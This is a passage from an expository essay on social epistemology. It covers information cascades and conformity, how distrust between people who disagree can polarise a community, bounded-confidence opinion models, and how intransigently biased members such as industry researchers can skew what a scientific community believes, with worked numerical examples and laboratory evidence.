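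Differences in how much people conform can make their consensus more or less accurate. Buechel and colleagues give an example with two people whose starting estimates are correct on average but noisy. One of them, here called the leader, has a centrality of 0.8 and an error variance of 6. Her partner has a centrality of 0.2 and an error variance of 4. The table shows the expected squared error of their consensus.

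| Who conforms | Leader's weight | Partner's weight | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.8 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Partner only (k = 5/9) | 0.9 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Leader only (k = 5/6) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.4 |

When both are honest, the partner gains nothing from the conversation, because her own estimate already had an expected squared error of 4. If she conforms, the pair relies even more on the leader's worse estimate, but if the leader conforms, the pair does as well as any weighting of the two estimates could. In general, more conformity by a member helps the group if her weight multiplied by her error variance is larger than the group's expected squared error. This product is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 for the leader, which is above the group's 4, and 0.8 for the partner.

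The same reasoning applies to large societies. If a few people keep a substantial share of the influence, an honest society whose members average opinions will not reliably find the truth, however large it grows. Buechel and colleagues prove that it can still succeed if those people conform strongly enough for their influence to fade. This is consistent with the finding that a conformist hub does harm in a wheel, because the two models supply evidence differently. Buechel's agents receive all their evidence at the start, so a hub who conforms gives what others know more influence. In a bandit problem, a hub who conforms may stop testing the better action, and her neighbours then no longer get results from her tests of it.

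Influential people probably do not conform more than others in practice. Buechel and colleagues cite evidence that opinion leaders conform less, as their formula would predict, since refusing to conform is one way to gain influence. In that case, conformity helps a group only if the people who resist it are also better informed than the rest.

### How sensible people can copy an error

In Zollman's model, everyone forms an opinion before hearing anyone else's. But people often have to act one after another, and they see what earlier people did but not why. An investor, for example, sees which stocks others buy but not their research. In 1992 Banerjee, and independently Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, showed that this can lead to an information cascade, in which a run of people each sensibly follow earlier choices, so their own choices no longer reveal their evidence.

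Suppose A and B are equally likely to be the better action, and each person gets a private signal that is right two times in three. By Bayes' rule, every signal for A doubles the odds of A, and every signal for B halves them. The first person follows her signal. If the second person's signal agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, his evidence is evenly balanced, and in this example he follows his own signal. The first two choices therefore reveal the first two signals.

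If the first two people both chose A, the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of A before the third person looks at her own signal. A signal for B would lower them only to 2 to 1, so she chooses A whatever her signal. The fourth person knows this and learns nothing from her choice, so he is in the same position as she was and also chooses A. The same is true of everyone after him, so the hundredth person knows no more than the third did. If the first two people disagree, their signals cancel and the third person is in the same position as the first.

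Two successive signals are both right with probability 4/9, both wrong with probability 1/9, and disagree with probability 4/9. If they disagree, the process starts again with the next pair. The first pair to agree is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so the group settles on the wrong answer one time in five. About 80% of groups are in a cascade after four people, and 98% are after ten.

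Being right 80% of the time is better than guessing alone, which succeeds 67% of the time, so each person is wise to follow the others. But the group could do far better by pooling its members' signals. The majority would then be right about 94% of the time in a group of 21, and more than 99.9% of the time in a group of 101. Zollman compares this to a public goods problem. Each person does better by taking account of earlier choices, but in doing so she hides her own signal from everyone who comes later.

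Nobody in this example wants to fit in, and everybody reasons perfectly. A group can therefore fail even when none of its members is biased, and people who act alike do not necessarily wish to conform. Weatherall and O'Connor accept that cascades and conformity can produce very similar behaviour. They cite a study in which Facebook users were twice as likely to "like" something if they saw that a friend had liked it. The users may have taken the friend's approval as a sign that the post was worth reading, or they may have wanted to agree with a friend. In another experiment they cite, people copied the group more often when its members shared a social identity, which suggests that people can have both motives at once.

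The risk of a wrong cascade depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. Suppose signals are right with probability p, and someone with balanced evidence follows her own signal with probability f. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues, in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, give a formula that, in this notation, is

chance of a wrong cascade = (1 − p)(1 − fp) / (1 − 2fp(1 − p))

If each person's own signal is right with probability p = 2/3, the chance that the group settles on the wrong answer depends on what people do when their evidence is balanced. It is 20% if they always follow their own signal, 29% if they toss a coin and 33% if they always follow the person before them. In the last case everyone is copying the first person, so the group does no better than one person guessing alone. A person with balanced evidence is no less likely to be right if she follows her own signal,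 and doing so helps those who come after her.

Cascades also depend on a limit to how strong a private signal can be. Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that a group will eventually converge on the correct answer if there is always a chance that someone will receive a signal strong enough to outweigh any amount of contrary social evidence. When such a signal is possible, following the crowd is slightly informative, because it shows that the follower didn't receive one. Confidence in the majority's choice can therefore keep growing, but a strong enough signal can always overturn it, and if the majority is wrong, someone eventually receives one. Mohseni and Williams's conformists always reach the truth for a similar reason.

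Most real evidence probably falls short of this condition, but not necessarily by much. If each person privately sees one ten-trial test of B with ε = 0.1, the strongest possible result, ten successes or ten failures, shifts the odds by a factor of 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. People who reason correctly will therefore ignore their own tests only once others' choices have pushed the odds to about 58 to 1, when the group is wrong less than 2% of the time. The one-in-five failure rate comes from signals so coarse that two of them are enough to make everyone else ignore their own.

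### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997) tested the theory in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*. In each round, six participants took turns privately seeing one draw from an urn, hearing the earlier guesses, and publicly guessing which of two urns the draw came from. Their private signals were right two times in three, and they earned money for correct guesses. Cascades formed in most of the rounds in which the theory predicted them. But by Goeree and colleagues' count, participants whose own signal contradicted a cascade went against it more than a quarter of the time, compared with less than 5% for those whose signal agreed with it.

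It is hard to tell from such data whether people are copying. In a correct cascade with these signals, two thirds of the participants hold a signal that agrees with the crowd, and they would make the same guess if they ignored the crowd. Huck and Oechssler (1999), in *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, tested whether people were applying Bayes' rule and found that the simple rule "follow your own signal" explained their choices much better.

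Six people are also too few to show whether a cascade lasts. In 2002 and 2003, Goeree and colleagues ran sequences of 20 or 40 people at Caltech and UCLA. Participants could communicate only through their guesses, and earned a dollar for a correct guess and ten cents for a wrong one. The urns held nine balls, split either 5 to 4 or 6 to 3 between two colours, so signals were right 56% or 67% of the time. Under the standard theory, nearly every sequence should have fallen into one cascade and stayed there, but only 25 of the 322 did. In sequences of 40 with the weaker signals, seven or eight cascades formed and collapsed on average, each lasting about two guesses.

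In 84% of cases, the people who broke a cascade had drawn a ball that contradicted the crowd, so their guesses gave real information to the people after them. After a correct cascade broke, the next one was wrong less than 6% of the time, while after a wrong cascade broke, the next one was correct about 21% of the time. Groups therefore tended to improve, but slowly, because most wrong cascades that broke formed again on the same wrong answer.

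Goeree and colleagues explain this with a model in which people sometimes make mistakes, but make fewer when mistakes would reduce their expected payoff more. With the weaker signals, someone whose own signal contradicts two earlier guesses has a 56% chance of being right if she follows the others and a 44% chance if she follows her signal. The difference is small, so she often follows her signal. With signals that are right 75% of the time, doing so would reduce her chance from 75% to 25%. In one extra session with signals of that quality, 28 of 30 sequences stayed in a single cascade. Because people sometimes make mistakes, every guess in this model carries some information, and beliefs converge on the truth in the long run. In Smith and Sørensen's model, very strong signals produce the same convergence.

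Participants also gave too much weight to their own signals. Goeree and colleagues found that allowing for this bias improved their model's fit, and that the bias made groups learn somewhat faster. Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) found another form of the bias when people had to pay for their signals. If all signals are equally reliable, the second person has no reason to buy one, since it could at most leave her evidence balanced. Zollman reports that participants in this study bought signals too often, as if private information were worth more than it is.

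But people sometimes rely too much on others. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues (2010) found that participants failed to discount the later guesses in a cascade, which carry almost no information because those people would have guessed the same way regardless of their own signals. Some participants received a stronger signal that should have led them to break the cascade, but they did not always do so. If someone mistakes eight copied guesses for eight independent opinions, it is reasonable, given that belief, for her to ignore even good evidence against them. So people seem to copy too little when a cascade is short, which helps the group, and to trust it too much once it is long, which makes errors harder to correct.

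Many participants in the cascade experiments refused to follow a group that was probably right, whereas Asch's participants often went along with a group that was plainly wrong. This difference suggests that agreeing with people face to face and learning from their choices are separate habits, and that someone can argue for copying without defending both.

### What happens when people can share evidence

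Weatherall and O'Connor accept that the benefit Zollman found is real, but argue that it arises only in special cases where people can share information only by conforming. Agents in the bandit model can learn directly from their colleagues' results, and they keep gathering new evidence, so copying adds little and still has its drawbacks.

The reply is right that copying is a substitute for sharing evidence, and usually a poor one. If Zollman's eleven agents in a complete network shared their signals, each would be right 75% of the time, the same as if she had copied the majority, and copying afterwards would change nothing. In a cascade, twenty-one people who announced their signals along with their choices could be right 94% of the time, instead of about 80% by copying. Zollman's argument gives people who can share their evidence no reason to rely on conformity instead.

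But situations in which people cannot share their evidence are more common than "special cases" suggests. Zollman points out that politicians learn what voters want from how they vote, and that people learn their friends' tastes from what those friends order. Most people who choose a doctor, a school or a savings account know what others chose but little about why. Even where the data are public, few people have the time or training to read them. The reply therefore works well for scientists in the same field who publish their results, the case Weatherall and O'Connor had in mind, but much less well for the public.

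Weatherall and O'Connor also mention that the benefit Zollman found from copying requires initial opinions that are better than chance, whereas their own agents do not start with good opinions. This difference may matter more for their medical examples. They think their assumption suits cases like hand-washing, where a new practice works but people are initially sceptical of it. If eleven physicians each had a 40% chance of starting with the right opinion, copying the majority in a complete network would reduce that chance to 25%. This objection would hold even if the physicians could not share their data.

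Zollman's agents also receive all their signals before anyone copies, so conformity cannot stop them from gathering evidence, as it can in a bandit problem. Neither model covers a physician who sees which treatments her colleagues choose but not how their patients fare. By copying them, she would benefit from what they already knew, but if they all copied one another, nobody would test the treatment most of them had rejected.

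## The view that distrust between people who disagree derails learning

In the bandit models discussed so far, agents believe every result their neighbours report. Real researchers, however, often doubt data from colleagues whose views they think are badly wrong. O'Connor and Weatherall argue that this distrust can permanently split a community, even if its members are honest, share all their results and have the same goal.

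One example is the dispute over chronic Lyme disease. In the mid-1970s hundreds of people around Lyme, Connecticut, had joint pain, extreme fatigue and "brain fog". The rheumatologist Allen Steere identified their condition as a new disease, he and others traced it to tick bites, and the entomologist Willy Burgdorfer isolated the bacterium responsible. A course of antibiotics often made patients much better. Steere later came to worry that doctors were using Lyme as a catch-all diagnosis and giving harmful courses of antibiotics to people who didn't need them. He began to argue for more careful diagnosis, and by the 1990s he was getting death threats from Lyme patients.

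Many patients with lasting symptoms, and the "Lyme-literate" physicians who treat them, believe that the infection can survive a short course of antibiotics and that longer courses help. They point to studies in which macaques and other animals still tested positive after intense treatment. Most physicians blame the symptoms on damage from the earlier infection, or on other poorly understood conditions such as chronic fatigue syndrome. They cite controlled trials, published in 2001, in which long-term antibiotics brought no benefit. Each side can read the other's studies but discounts them. Establishment physicians regard the Lyme-literate ones as quacks, and the Lyme-literate physicians think industry interests have swayed Steere and his collaborators. O'Connor and Weatherall believe that most physicians on both sides want to relieve their patients' suffering and find its cause, which makes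 the lasting split puzzling.

### How an agent treats a result she doubts

Bayes' rule tells an agent how to respond to evidence she is certain of. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a more general rule for evidence that one is not certain is real. Suppose Ian tells Jill that he tested action B and got a certain result, E. Jill works out what she would believe if he did get that result and what she would believe if he didn't. She then averages the two, weighting each by how likely she thinks it is:

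new credence = P(B is better, given E) × P(E is real) + P(B is better, given not-E) × P(E is not real)

Jeffrey's rule leaves open how likely Jill should think it is that the result is real. In O'Connor and Weatherall's model this depends on d, the distance between her credence and Ian's, and on m, the strength of distrust:

P(E is real) = 1 − min(1, d·m) × (1 − prior P(E))

The prior P(E) is the probability Jill gave to such a result before Ian reported it. If she and Ian have the same credence, d is 0 and she is certain that the result is real. The further apart their credences are, the less confident she is. Once d·m reaches 1, her confidence is the prior P(E), so his report doesn't change her credence. An agent therefore ignores anyone whose credence differs from hers by 1/m or more. Her own results are at distance 0, so she always trusts them fully.

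Substituting the second formula into the first gives a simpler description of what Jill does. If d·m is below 1,

new credence = (1 − d·m) × (credence with full trust) + d·m × (old credence)

She moves in the same direction as a trusting listener would, but covers only a fraction of the distance, 1 − d·m.

For example, let ε = 0.1, n = 10 and m = 2, so that agents ignore anyone 0.5 or more away. Ian starts at 0.60, gets 7 successes in 10 trials and rises to 0.88. Jill starts at 0.20. With full trust she would rise to about 0.56 and begin testing B herself. But because she and Ian started 0.40 apart, she makes only a fifth of that move and reaches 0.27. They are now 0.61 apart, beyond the cut-off, so she ignores Ian unless bad results bring him back towards her or a more moderate colleague persuades her. The table shows what happens if Ian gets 7 successes again, and what would happen if Jill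 had started at 0.30.

| | Ian | Jill, from 0.20 | Jill, from 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any report | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| After 7 successes | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| After 7 more | 0.97 | 0.27 | just over 0.50 |

The Jill who starts at 0.30 will now test B for herself and believe what she finds. The Jill who starts at 0.20 is stuck. Ian's first result was good evidence and moved her in the right direction, but it moved him much further, so the gap between them widened.

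In a second version of the model, learners shift their beliefs away from what distrusted evidence supports, which O'Connor and Weatherall call anti-updating. They drop the cap of 1 on d·m, so Jill's confidence in a report can fall below the prior P(E), though never below zero. If her credence that B is better is 0.27, Ian's is 0.88, and he reports another 7 successes, she becomes certain that he did not get that result, and her credence falls to 0.23. If he had reported 7 failures instead, it would have risen to 0.31. Since B is better, his reports usually favour it, and over time they move her towards certainty that A is better.

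### What distrust does to a community

O'Connor and Weatherall simulated communities of 2 to 20 agents, with m between 0 and 3, and ran each combination of settings 1,000 times. They used only complete networks, so everyone received every result and nobody could go wrong for lack of information. In the version where agents ignore colleagues whose beliefs are too far from their own, 40% of runs ended in a correct consensus, 10% in an incorrect one and 50% in polarisation. These shares depend on which settings the modeller includes, and O'Connor and Weatherall warn against taking them too seriously. They count a community as polarised if even one member holds out, which is why larger communities polarised slightly more often.

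A sceptic can hold out permanently only if her credence is at least 1/m below that of the agents who are sure of B. At m = 1 this is impossible because no two agents' credences ever differ by a full 1, so every community eventually agrees. At m = 1.1, someone with a credence of 0.04 ignores a colleague at 0.99. At m = 2 or more, every agent who prefers A ignores a colleague who is completely certain of B. Only people who are still moderately unsure can persuade her, so a community has to win over its sceptics before the believers become too confident.

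Distrust too weak to split a community still slows agreement. With six agents and B succeeding 55% of the time, communities at m = 1 took two to three times as long on average to agree as communities with full trust. In the meantime, some members could have credences above 0.99 while others were still below 0.5. As m rose further, a larger share of agents ended up with the false belief. Polarisation was less common when B was much better than A, but it still occurred in almost all runs once trust was low enough. Anti-updating made polarisation slightly more frequent and usually increased the number of false beliefs, because confident believers drove away moderates whom other moderates might have persuaded.

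O'Connor and Weatherall tried several other trust functions and got similar results, provided that evidence stopped counting at some distance between beliefs. If influence shrinks with distance but never reaches zero, a split is not strictly permanent, though it may last so long that it is practically so.

The model captures the distrust in the Lyme dispute better than it captures the evidence in it. In a bandit problem, people who prefer A learn nothing new about B, and those who believe B is better turn out to be right. But the physicians who doubt long-term antibiotics cite trials of the treatment, so each side has evidence that the other discounts. O'Connor and Weatherall claim only that such a split could arise without bad research, bribery or biased reasoning.

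To bring the two sides together, they suggest that a neutral group, perhaps convened by the US National Science Foundation, should review the evidence. In the model this could work for a while. At m = 2, a sceptic at 0.27, who ignores the believers entirely, would give a reviewer at 0.50 a little over half of full weight. But a sceptic at 0.01 would give the same reviewer only 2% of full weight. The reviewer also has to follow the evidence without moving so close to the believers that the sceptics stop listening.

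### How distrust can link unrelated beliefs

Americans who reject climate science also tend to believe that widespread gun ownership poses little risk, although neither belief is evidence for the other. One explanation is that both beliefs have a common source. The cognitive scientist George Lakoff, for instance, argues that conservatives think of government as a strict father and progressives think of it as a nurturing parent, and that their views on many separate issues follow from this. Weatherall and O'Connor (2018), in *Endogenous Epistemic Factionalization*, show that distrust could produce such correlations between beliefs without a common source.

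The agents in this model face two unrelated bandit problems at once and have a credence about each. They judge one another by the straight-line distance between their pairs of credences. Suppose m = 2 and Ian and Jill differ by 0.6 on the first problem and 0.1 on the second. If Jill judged Ian only by their disagreement on the second problem, she would give his evidence about it 80% of full weight. But the combined distance is √(0.6² + 0.1²), or about 0.61, so she ignores his evidence about both problems.

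In the simplest set-up, half the community is already certain that B is better on the first problem and the other half is certain that it is worse. Two agents from opposite camps are therefore at least 1 apart in their beliefs, however closely they agree on the second problem. With m at 1 or more, neither camp learns anything from the other, so each has to settle the second problem on its own. Beliefs about the two problems ended up more strongly correlated than when agents judged trust separately for each problem. Chance determined which belief about the second problem each camp came to hold. Weatherall and O'Connor point out that the initial divide could also be party membership or any other identity that affects whom people trust, and the new belief would line up with it despite being unrelated.

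Factions also formed without an initial divide, when agents started with random credences on both problems, because agents who came to trust each other on one subject listened to each other on both. The correlation between beliefs on the two problems was strongest at intermediate values of m. At high values, communities could split into four camps, one for each combination of beliefs. The same pattern appeared with three problems, though it was usually weaker.

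The share of true beliefs fell as m rose, mainly because the mistaken camp grew towards half of the community. Communities that agreed on a falsehood did not become much more common. The share of true beliefs rose slightly in only one case, when m increased from 0 to about 0.7 in the set-up with two existing camps. Everyone still influences everyone else in that range, and Weatherall and O'Connor think the Zollman effect explains the increase.

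The harm also depends on how agents combine their disagreements on different subjects. If they judged each other by the subject on which they were closest, each extra subject would be another chance to find common ground. Weatherall and O'Connor mention this alternative and accept that people may use various rules. Fredrik Jansson and Anandi Hattiangadi found similar factions in a different kind of model, where agents exchange ideas and accept or reject them depending on who presents them. Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026) reports that two large groups with opposing sets of opinions often emerged, although the issues were independent at the start.

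### Agents who learn whom to trust

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents use a fixed rule for trust. In Laputa, a simulation program that Staffan Angere and Erik Olsson developed, agents learn how reliable their sources are while they are learning about the world. Olsson (2013), in *A Bayesian Simulation Model of Group Deliberation and Polarization*, describes how it works. Each agent has a credence about one claim, here that B is better, and a range of beliefs about how often each source is right. The average of that range, t, is her trust in the source. Sources report only a verdict for or against the claim. After a verdict in favour,

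new odds = old odds × t / (1 − t)

If Jill's credence in B is 0.70 and t is 0.75, a verdict in favour of B raises her credence to 0.88. If t is 0.50, she thinks the source is no more reliable than a coin toss, so her credence stays at 0.70. If t is 0.38, she thinks the source is wrong more often than right, so she treats its verdict as evidence against B and her credence falls to 0.59.

She also comes to trust a source more when it agrees with what she already believes and less when it contradicts her, as the next table shows.

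| | Verdict agrees with her | Verdict contradicts her |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source (t above 0.5) | Belief strengthens, trust rises | Belief weakens, trust falls |
| Distrusted source (t below 0.5) | Belief weakens, trust rises | Belief strengthens, trust falls |

When Olsson's agents were truthful, trusted each other and leaned the same way at the start, almost all of them became nearly certain of what they had already suspected. But distrust could divide even agents who began in agreement. In one simulation, two truthful agents both leaned towards the same claim, but their average trust in each other was only 0.38. Both argued for the claim, and each took the other's argument as evidence against it. One lost enough confidence to start arguing the opposite. The other, still distrustful, took those new arguments as evidence for the claim, and the two ended up certain of opposite conclusions.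 Agents who start with the same credence could not split this way in O'Connor and Weatherall's model, where two people with the same credence trust each other completely.

Like agents who average opinions, Laputa's listeners count a repeated opinion as fresh evidence. Olsson's solution is to interpret each message as a new argument. Pallavicini, Hallsson and Kappel (2018), in *Polarization in groups of Bayesian agents*, tested whether this double counting caused Laputa's communities to divide. They simulated groups of 50 agents who talked to each other and also consulted outside sources. According to Olsson (2020), *Why Bayesian Agents Polarize*, all 285 kinds of group polarised to some degree, most of them to the maximum. Preventing agents from repeating themselves between inquiries made no difference. Groups also polarised when agents could not learn whom to trust, and learning trust only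 sped up a split that was already under way.

Olsson traces polarisation to agents who think a source may be systematically wrong and therefore treat its messages as evidence that the opposite is true. Two agents who disagree about whether a source is systematically wrong will draw opposite conclusions from the same message. Polarisation in Laputa thus depends on something very like anti-updating, while O'Connor and Weatherall's agents can polarise merely by ignoring each other.

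### Averaging only with the like-minded

Agents who share only opinions can also become divided just by ignoring people. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause 2002) adapts the averaging model. Each agent holds an opinion from 0 to 1 and averages it only with opinions within a fixed distance of her own, called the bound of confidence.

Suppose six people hold the opinions 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, and the bound is 0.2. Everyone can hear her immediate neighbours, so influence can spread through the whole group. The two people at the ends have a neighbour on only one side, so they move inwards first, to 0.1 and 0.9. As the outer opinions bunch together, they pull on the people next to them. After five rounds, three people are between 0.31 and 0.38 and the other three are between 0.62 and 0.69. The gap in the middle is now wider than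 0.2, so neither group can hear the other and the gap can never close. In the next round the groups settle at about 0.33 and 0.67.

Larger groups behave in much the same way. Hegselmann and Krause started 625 agents with random opinions. With a bound of 0.01, the agents ended up with 38 different opinions. With 0.15 they formed two camps, and with 0.25 they reached a consensus. These were single runs, but repeated simulations also generally went from many opinions to two to one as the bound widened. However, Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, writes that the original analysis wrongly suggested smooth transitions, when they are "wild, chaotic and non-monotonic". A community in this model can therefore end up more divided after its members become slightly more open to each other.

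In 2006 Hegselmann and Krause added a true value that pulls opinions toward it. According to O'Connor and Weatherall, they found that everyone eventually reaches the truth if every agent is pulled even slightly. This is an important limit on the view that distrust derails learning, because distrustful people can still learn if direct evidence keeps moving each of them toward the truth. The bandit model lacks this direct correction because a sceptic never tries B, so she depends on the people she distrusts for evidence about it.

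### Are these agents unreasonable?

O'Connor and Weatherall think the agents' rule is defensible, though they do not claim that the agents are perfectly rational. Scientists cannot directly observe how reliable a colleague is, so they have to rely on signs, such as whether the colleague has reached correct conclusions before. They can judge that only by their own beliefs. If a paediatrician tells you that cow's milk has no nutrition in it, you have reason to be wary of the next data she offers. The agents also do not favour evidence that suits them. In the version where they discount without anti-updating, they give evidence against B from a colleague with distant beliefs as little weight as evidence for it.

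But in the simulations this wariness is always misplaced, because everyone tests equally well and reports honestly. Ian's results are as good as Jill's own, whatever he believes. Weatherall and O'Connor acknowledge this limitation, and Weatherall's 2025 lecture slides, *Polarization and Factionalization*, still list it as a major one. Distrust may do more good where some members mislead the rest.

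The philosopher Jonathan Weisberg raises the more technical objection that these agents' final opinions can depend on the order in which they hear evidence, whereas a rational person's should depend only on what the evidence is. Suppose Jill is at 0.30, with m = 2 as before. Ian, at 0.60, and Kay, at 0.85, each have 7 successes to report. If Ian reports first, Jill rises to 0.45, which brings her within 0.5 of Kay. Kay's report then takes her to 0.53, and she starts testing B. If Kay reports first, Jill ignores her because their opinions are too far apart. Ian's report then takes Jill to 0.45, and she stays with A.

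The order of reports can matter under other trust formulas too, even if Jill never ignores anyone completely, because each report changes her credence and her credence determines how much she trusts the next speaker. O'Connor and Weatherall note that one can recast their trust function as ordinary Bayesian reasoning about how likely Ian is to report a result that he did or did not get. That may justify Jill's response to any single report, but not to the whole sequence, because a consistent Bayesian would reach the same credence if the same reports came in a different order.

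Weisberg's objection seems right. It undermines the suggestion that a community could polarise while every member reasons impeccably, but it gives less reason to doubt that distrust can polarise a community. People who judge sources by their current opinions, and do not later reconsider reports they dismissed, may still behave much like Jill.

Pallavicini and her colleagues argue that Laputa's agents miss higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how well one is reasoning. If someone as careful as Jill disagrees with her, she should trust him less, but she should also trust her own inquiries less. Laputa's agents do only the former. Olsson replies that the proposed correction cannot remove polarisation, because Laputa's agents polarise even when nobody makes any inquiries, and so there is no trust in one's own inquiries to reduce. This answers the proposal as Pallavicini and her colleagues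 state it, but not the broader worry that somebody who finds half of her equally capable colleagues on the other side should not be nearly certain of anything.

Olsson also argues that a group can benefit while it polarises, if benefit is measured by its members' average credence in the truth. In one example, two people start with credences of 0.10 and 0.75 in a true claim and hear the same source repeatedly endorse it. The first distrusts the source and ends up near 0, while the second ends up near 1, so their average rises from 0.425 to 0.5. Such gains are common in Laputa, but the average is a poor measure of what happened to these two people, because the first went from doubting the truth to being almost sure it is false, and now takes what their only source says as evidence for the opposite.

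### Do people move against those they distrust?

Experiments give reasonable evidence that people discount what they hear from those who disagree with them. Weatherall and O'Connor cite a 2019 experiment by Marks and colleagues, in which people were less likely to trust someone with a good record on a task if they believed that person did not share their political views. The task had nothing to do with politics, so distrust spilled over from one subject to another, as Weatherall and O'Connor's model of factions requires. Olsson describes experiments by Collins and colleagues in which people lowered their opinion of a source's reliability when it told them something unexpected, which supports the way Laputa's agents learn.

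The evidence for anti-updating, which psychologists call the backfire effect, is much weaker. O'Connor and Weatherall cite a 2016 study by Cook and Lewandowsky in which conservatives became more sceptical about climate change after learning of the scientific consensus. In the best-known example, from 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it did.

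Later researchers had trouble finding the effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 participants. They chose divisive issues, on which people should be most likely to react against the facts, but concluded that none of the corrections triggered a backfire. People generally moved towards the facts, even when these were unwelcome to their side. Nyhan wrote in 2021 that corrections usually make beliefs at least somewhat more accurate, though the improvement often fades.

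These experiments do not rule out anti-updating, because they mostly tested how people react to unwelcome facts, whereas the models concern how people react to those they distrust. Someone may well take a known liar's word as a reason to believe the opposite. But the experiments make anti-updating a poor assumption about how people generally respond to opponents, which weakens both the anti-updating version of O'Connor and Weatherall's model and Olsson's explanation of polarisation in Laputa.

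The version in which agents merely ignore each other explains lasting disagreement without a backfire effect, but only if influence falls to zero once beliefs are far enough apart. If people always move slightly towards the evidence, whoever reports it, the model predicts that they will eventually agree after a long delay. The agents in these models never forget, so real disagreements could last longer than predicted if what people learn from their opponents fades before the next report arrives.

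## The view that biased members corrupt a community from within

O'Connor and Weatherall's agents distrusted colleagues who were all honest, but real communities include people with a product to sell. Holman and Bruner (2015), in *The problem of intransigently biased agents*, added a biased agent to a community of honest truth-seekers and concluded that she prevents it from ever converging to the truth. They had in mind medical research, where company scientists publish alongside everyone else. Some propagandists only pass selected results to policymakers, but Holman and Bruner's agent works inside the network, where her results change what the scientists believe and therefore what they test.

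### An agent who never changes her mind

The biased agent performs the worse action, A, in every round, whatever anyone else finds. Her results come from a distribution in which A succeeds more often than it really does. A company might get such results by testing its drug on unusually healthy patients. She supplies what looks like data, whereas the stubborn agents in opinion-averaging models only repeat an opinion. The honest agents are uncertain about both actions, as in Zollman's 2010 version of the bandit model. They do not know that she is biased, so they add her successes and failures to their counts as they would anyone else's.

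Suppose B succeeds 55% of the time and A 50%, but the biased agent's results show A succeeding 60% of the time. Suppose also that the honest agents have all settled on B. Their estimate of B stays close to 0.55. They have stopped testing A, so every new result about A comes from the biased agent, and their estimate of A rises towards 0.60. When it passes 0.55, they switch to A. Their own tests of A then lower the estimate until they return to B, and the biased agent's results start to raise it again.

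In a complete network where everyone runs the same number of trials, a short calculation gives the long-run balance. Let q be the success rate that the biased agent's results show for A, and h the number of honest agents. Each of her trials pulls the estimate of A above 0.55 by q − 0.55 on average, and each honest trial of A pulls it below by 0.05. The two forces balance when

share of time honest agents spend on A = (q − 0.55) / (0.05 × h)

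Ten honest agents spend about 10% of their time on the worse action when q is 0.60, and 30% when q is 0.70. If there are only three honest agents and q is 0.70, they spend 100% of their time on it and stay with A.

The community fails to converge in the sense that no agreement on B is permanent. It may still act correctly most of the time, and it need not settle on the falsehood. A modeller who stopped the simulation the first time everyone performed B would record a temporary agreement as a success.

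Whether "never" holds depends on how the model supplies evidence. In the first version, the biased agent can always draw people back to A because she is the only source of evidence about it once they abandon it. In the one-number version of the bandit model, everyone knows that A succeeds half the time, so she would have to bias results about B instead. But agents who favour B keep testing it. If B really succeeds 55% of the time and her results show 40%, each of her trials cancels two honest ones on average. Three or more honest testers can then outweigh her indefinitely, and the community can become permanently sure of B, though she still makes it more likely that they give up B early on. The result also holds only if she exaggerates enough. If her results showed A succeeding 54% of the time, the honest agents would eventually stay with B even in the first version.

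### Outnumbering her or ignoring her

Holman and Bruner explore two remedies. One is to connect the honest researchers more closely, so that the biased agent's results make up a smaller share of what each of them hears. In the formula above, going from ten honest voices to twenty halves the time that people spend on the worse action, from 10% to 5%. This is the reverse of the Zollman effect, where honest learners do better with fewer links. More links cannot remove the problem, because the biased agent's share never reaches zero.

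The other remedy lets agents choose whom to trust, so the network forms as they learn. They come to listen more to colleagues whose results fit their own observations, and they stop listening to anyone whose results are consistently out of line. These agents judge colleagues by their data, whereas O'Connor and Weatherall's agents judged them by their beliefs. Data are a much better test when some members are biased, because an honest person with an unusual opinion still gets ordinary results.

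How quickly it works depends on n, the number of trials in each test. Suppose the honest agents have tested A enough to know that it succeeds about half the time, and the biased agent reports a 60% success rate. The table shows how often an honest tester would get a rate at least that high by luck.

| Reported result | Chance of an honest result at least this good |
|---|---|
| 6 successes in 10 | 38% |
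| 60 in 100 | 3% |
| 600 in 1,000 | less than one in a billion |

A single report from a biased member is no reason to suspect anyone if it covers ten trials, but it is close to proof that something is wrong if it covers a thousand. Agents who keep records can combine the results of small tests, so their ability to detect bias ultimately depends on how much data they have from each colleague.

The biased agent could exaggerate less to avoid detection, but then she would achieve less. If she reports 56 successes in 100, an honest tester would get at least that many about 14% of the time. But the formula implies that she would keep ten honest agents on A only 2% of the time.

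A more serious weakness is that agents need a reliable standard to compare her with. If most of what they know about A came from her, an honest colleague who reports 50% will look like the outlier. The remedy therefore works best when agents have tested A for themselves before she has much influence. It also assumes that honest researchers studying the same action get similar results, which is often untrue in medicine because they measure success in different ways.

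### Bias without a biased researcher

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how industry can bias a community without changing any member's mind. Their example is a group of drugs for arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat. Many doctors believed that suppressing arrhythmias would prevent heart attacks, and prescribed these drugs widely. In 1989 a large randomised trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, reported that the drugs greatly increased a patient's chance of dying. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs killed tens of thousands of people, and perhaps hundreds of thousands.

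The Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown, who proposed the underlying hypothesis in 1979, had been cautious about it. He warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and thought that the vast majority of patients with arrhythmias needed no treatment. The Harvard group treated only high-risk patients and judged drugs by whether patients survived. Two other researchers, Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle, were more enthusiastic. They judged a drug by whether it suppressed arrhythmias, which they could measure in days or weeks. Measuring survival took years and cost far more.

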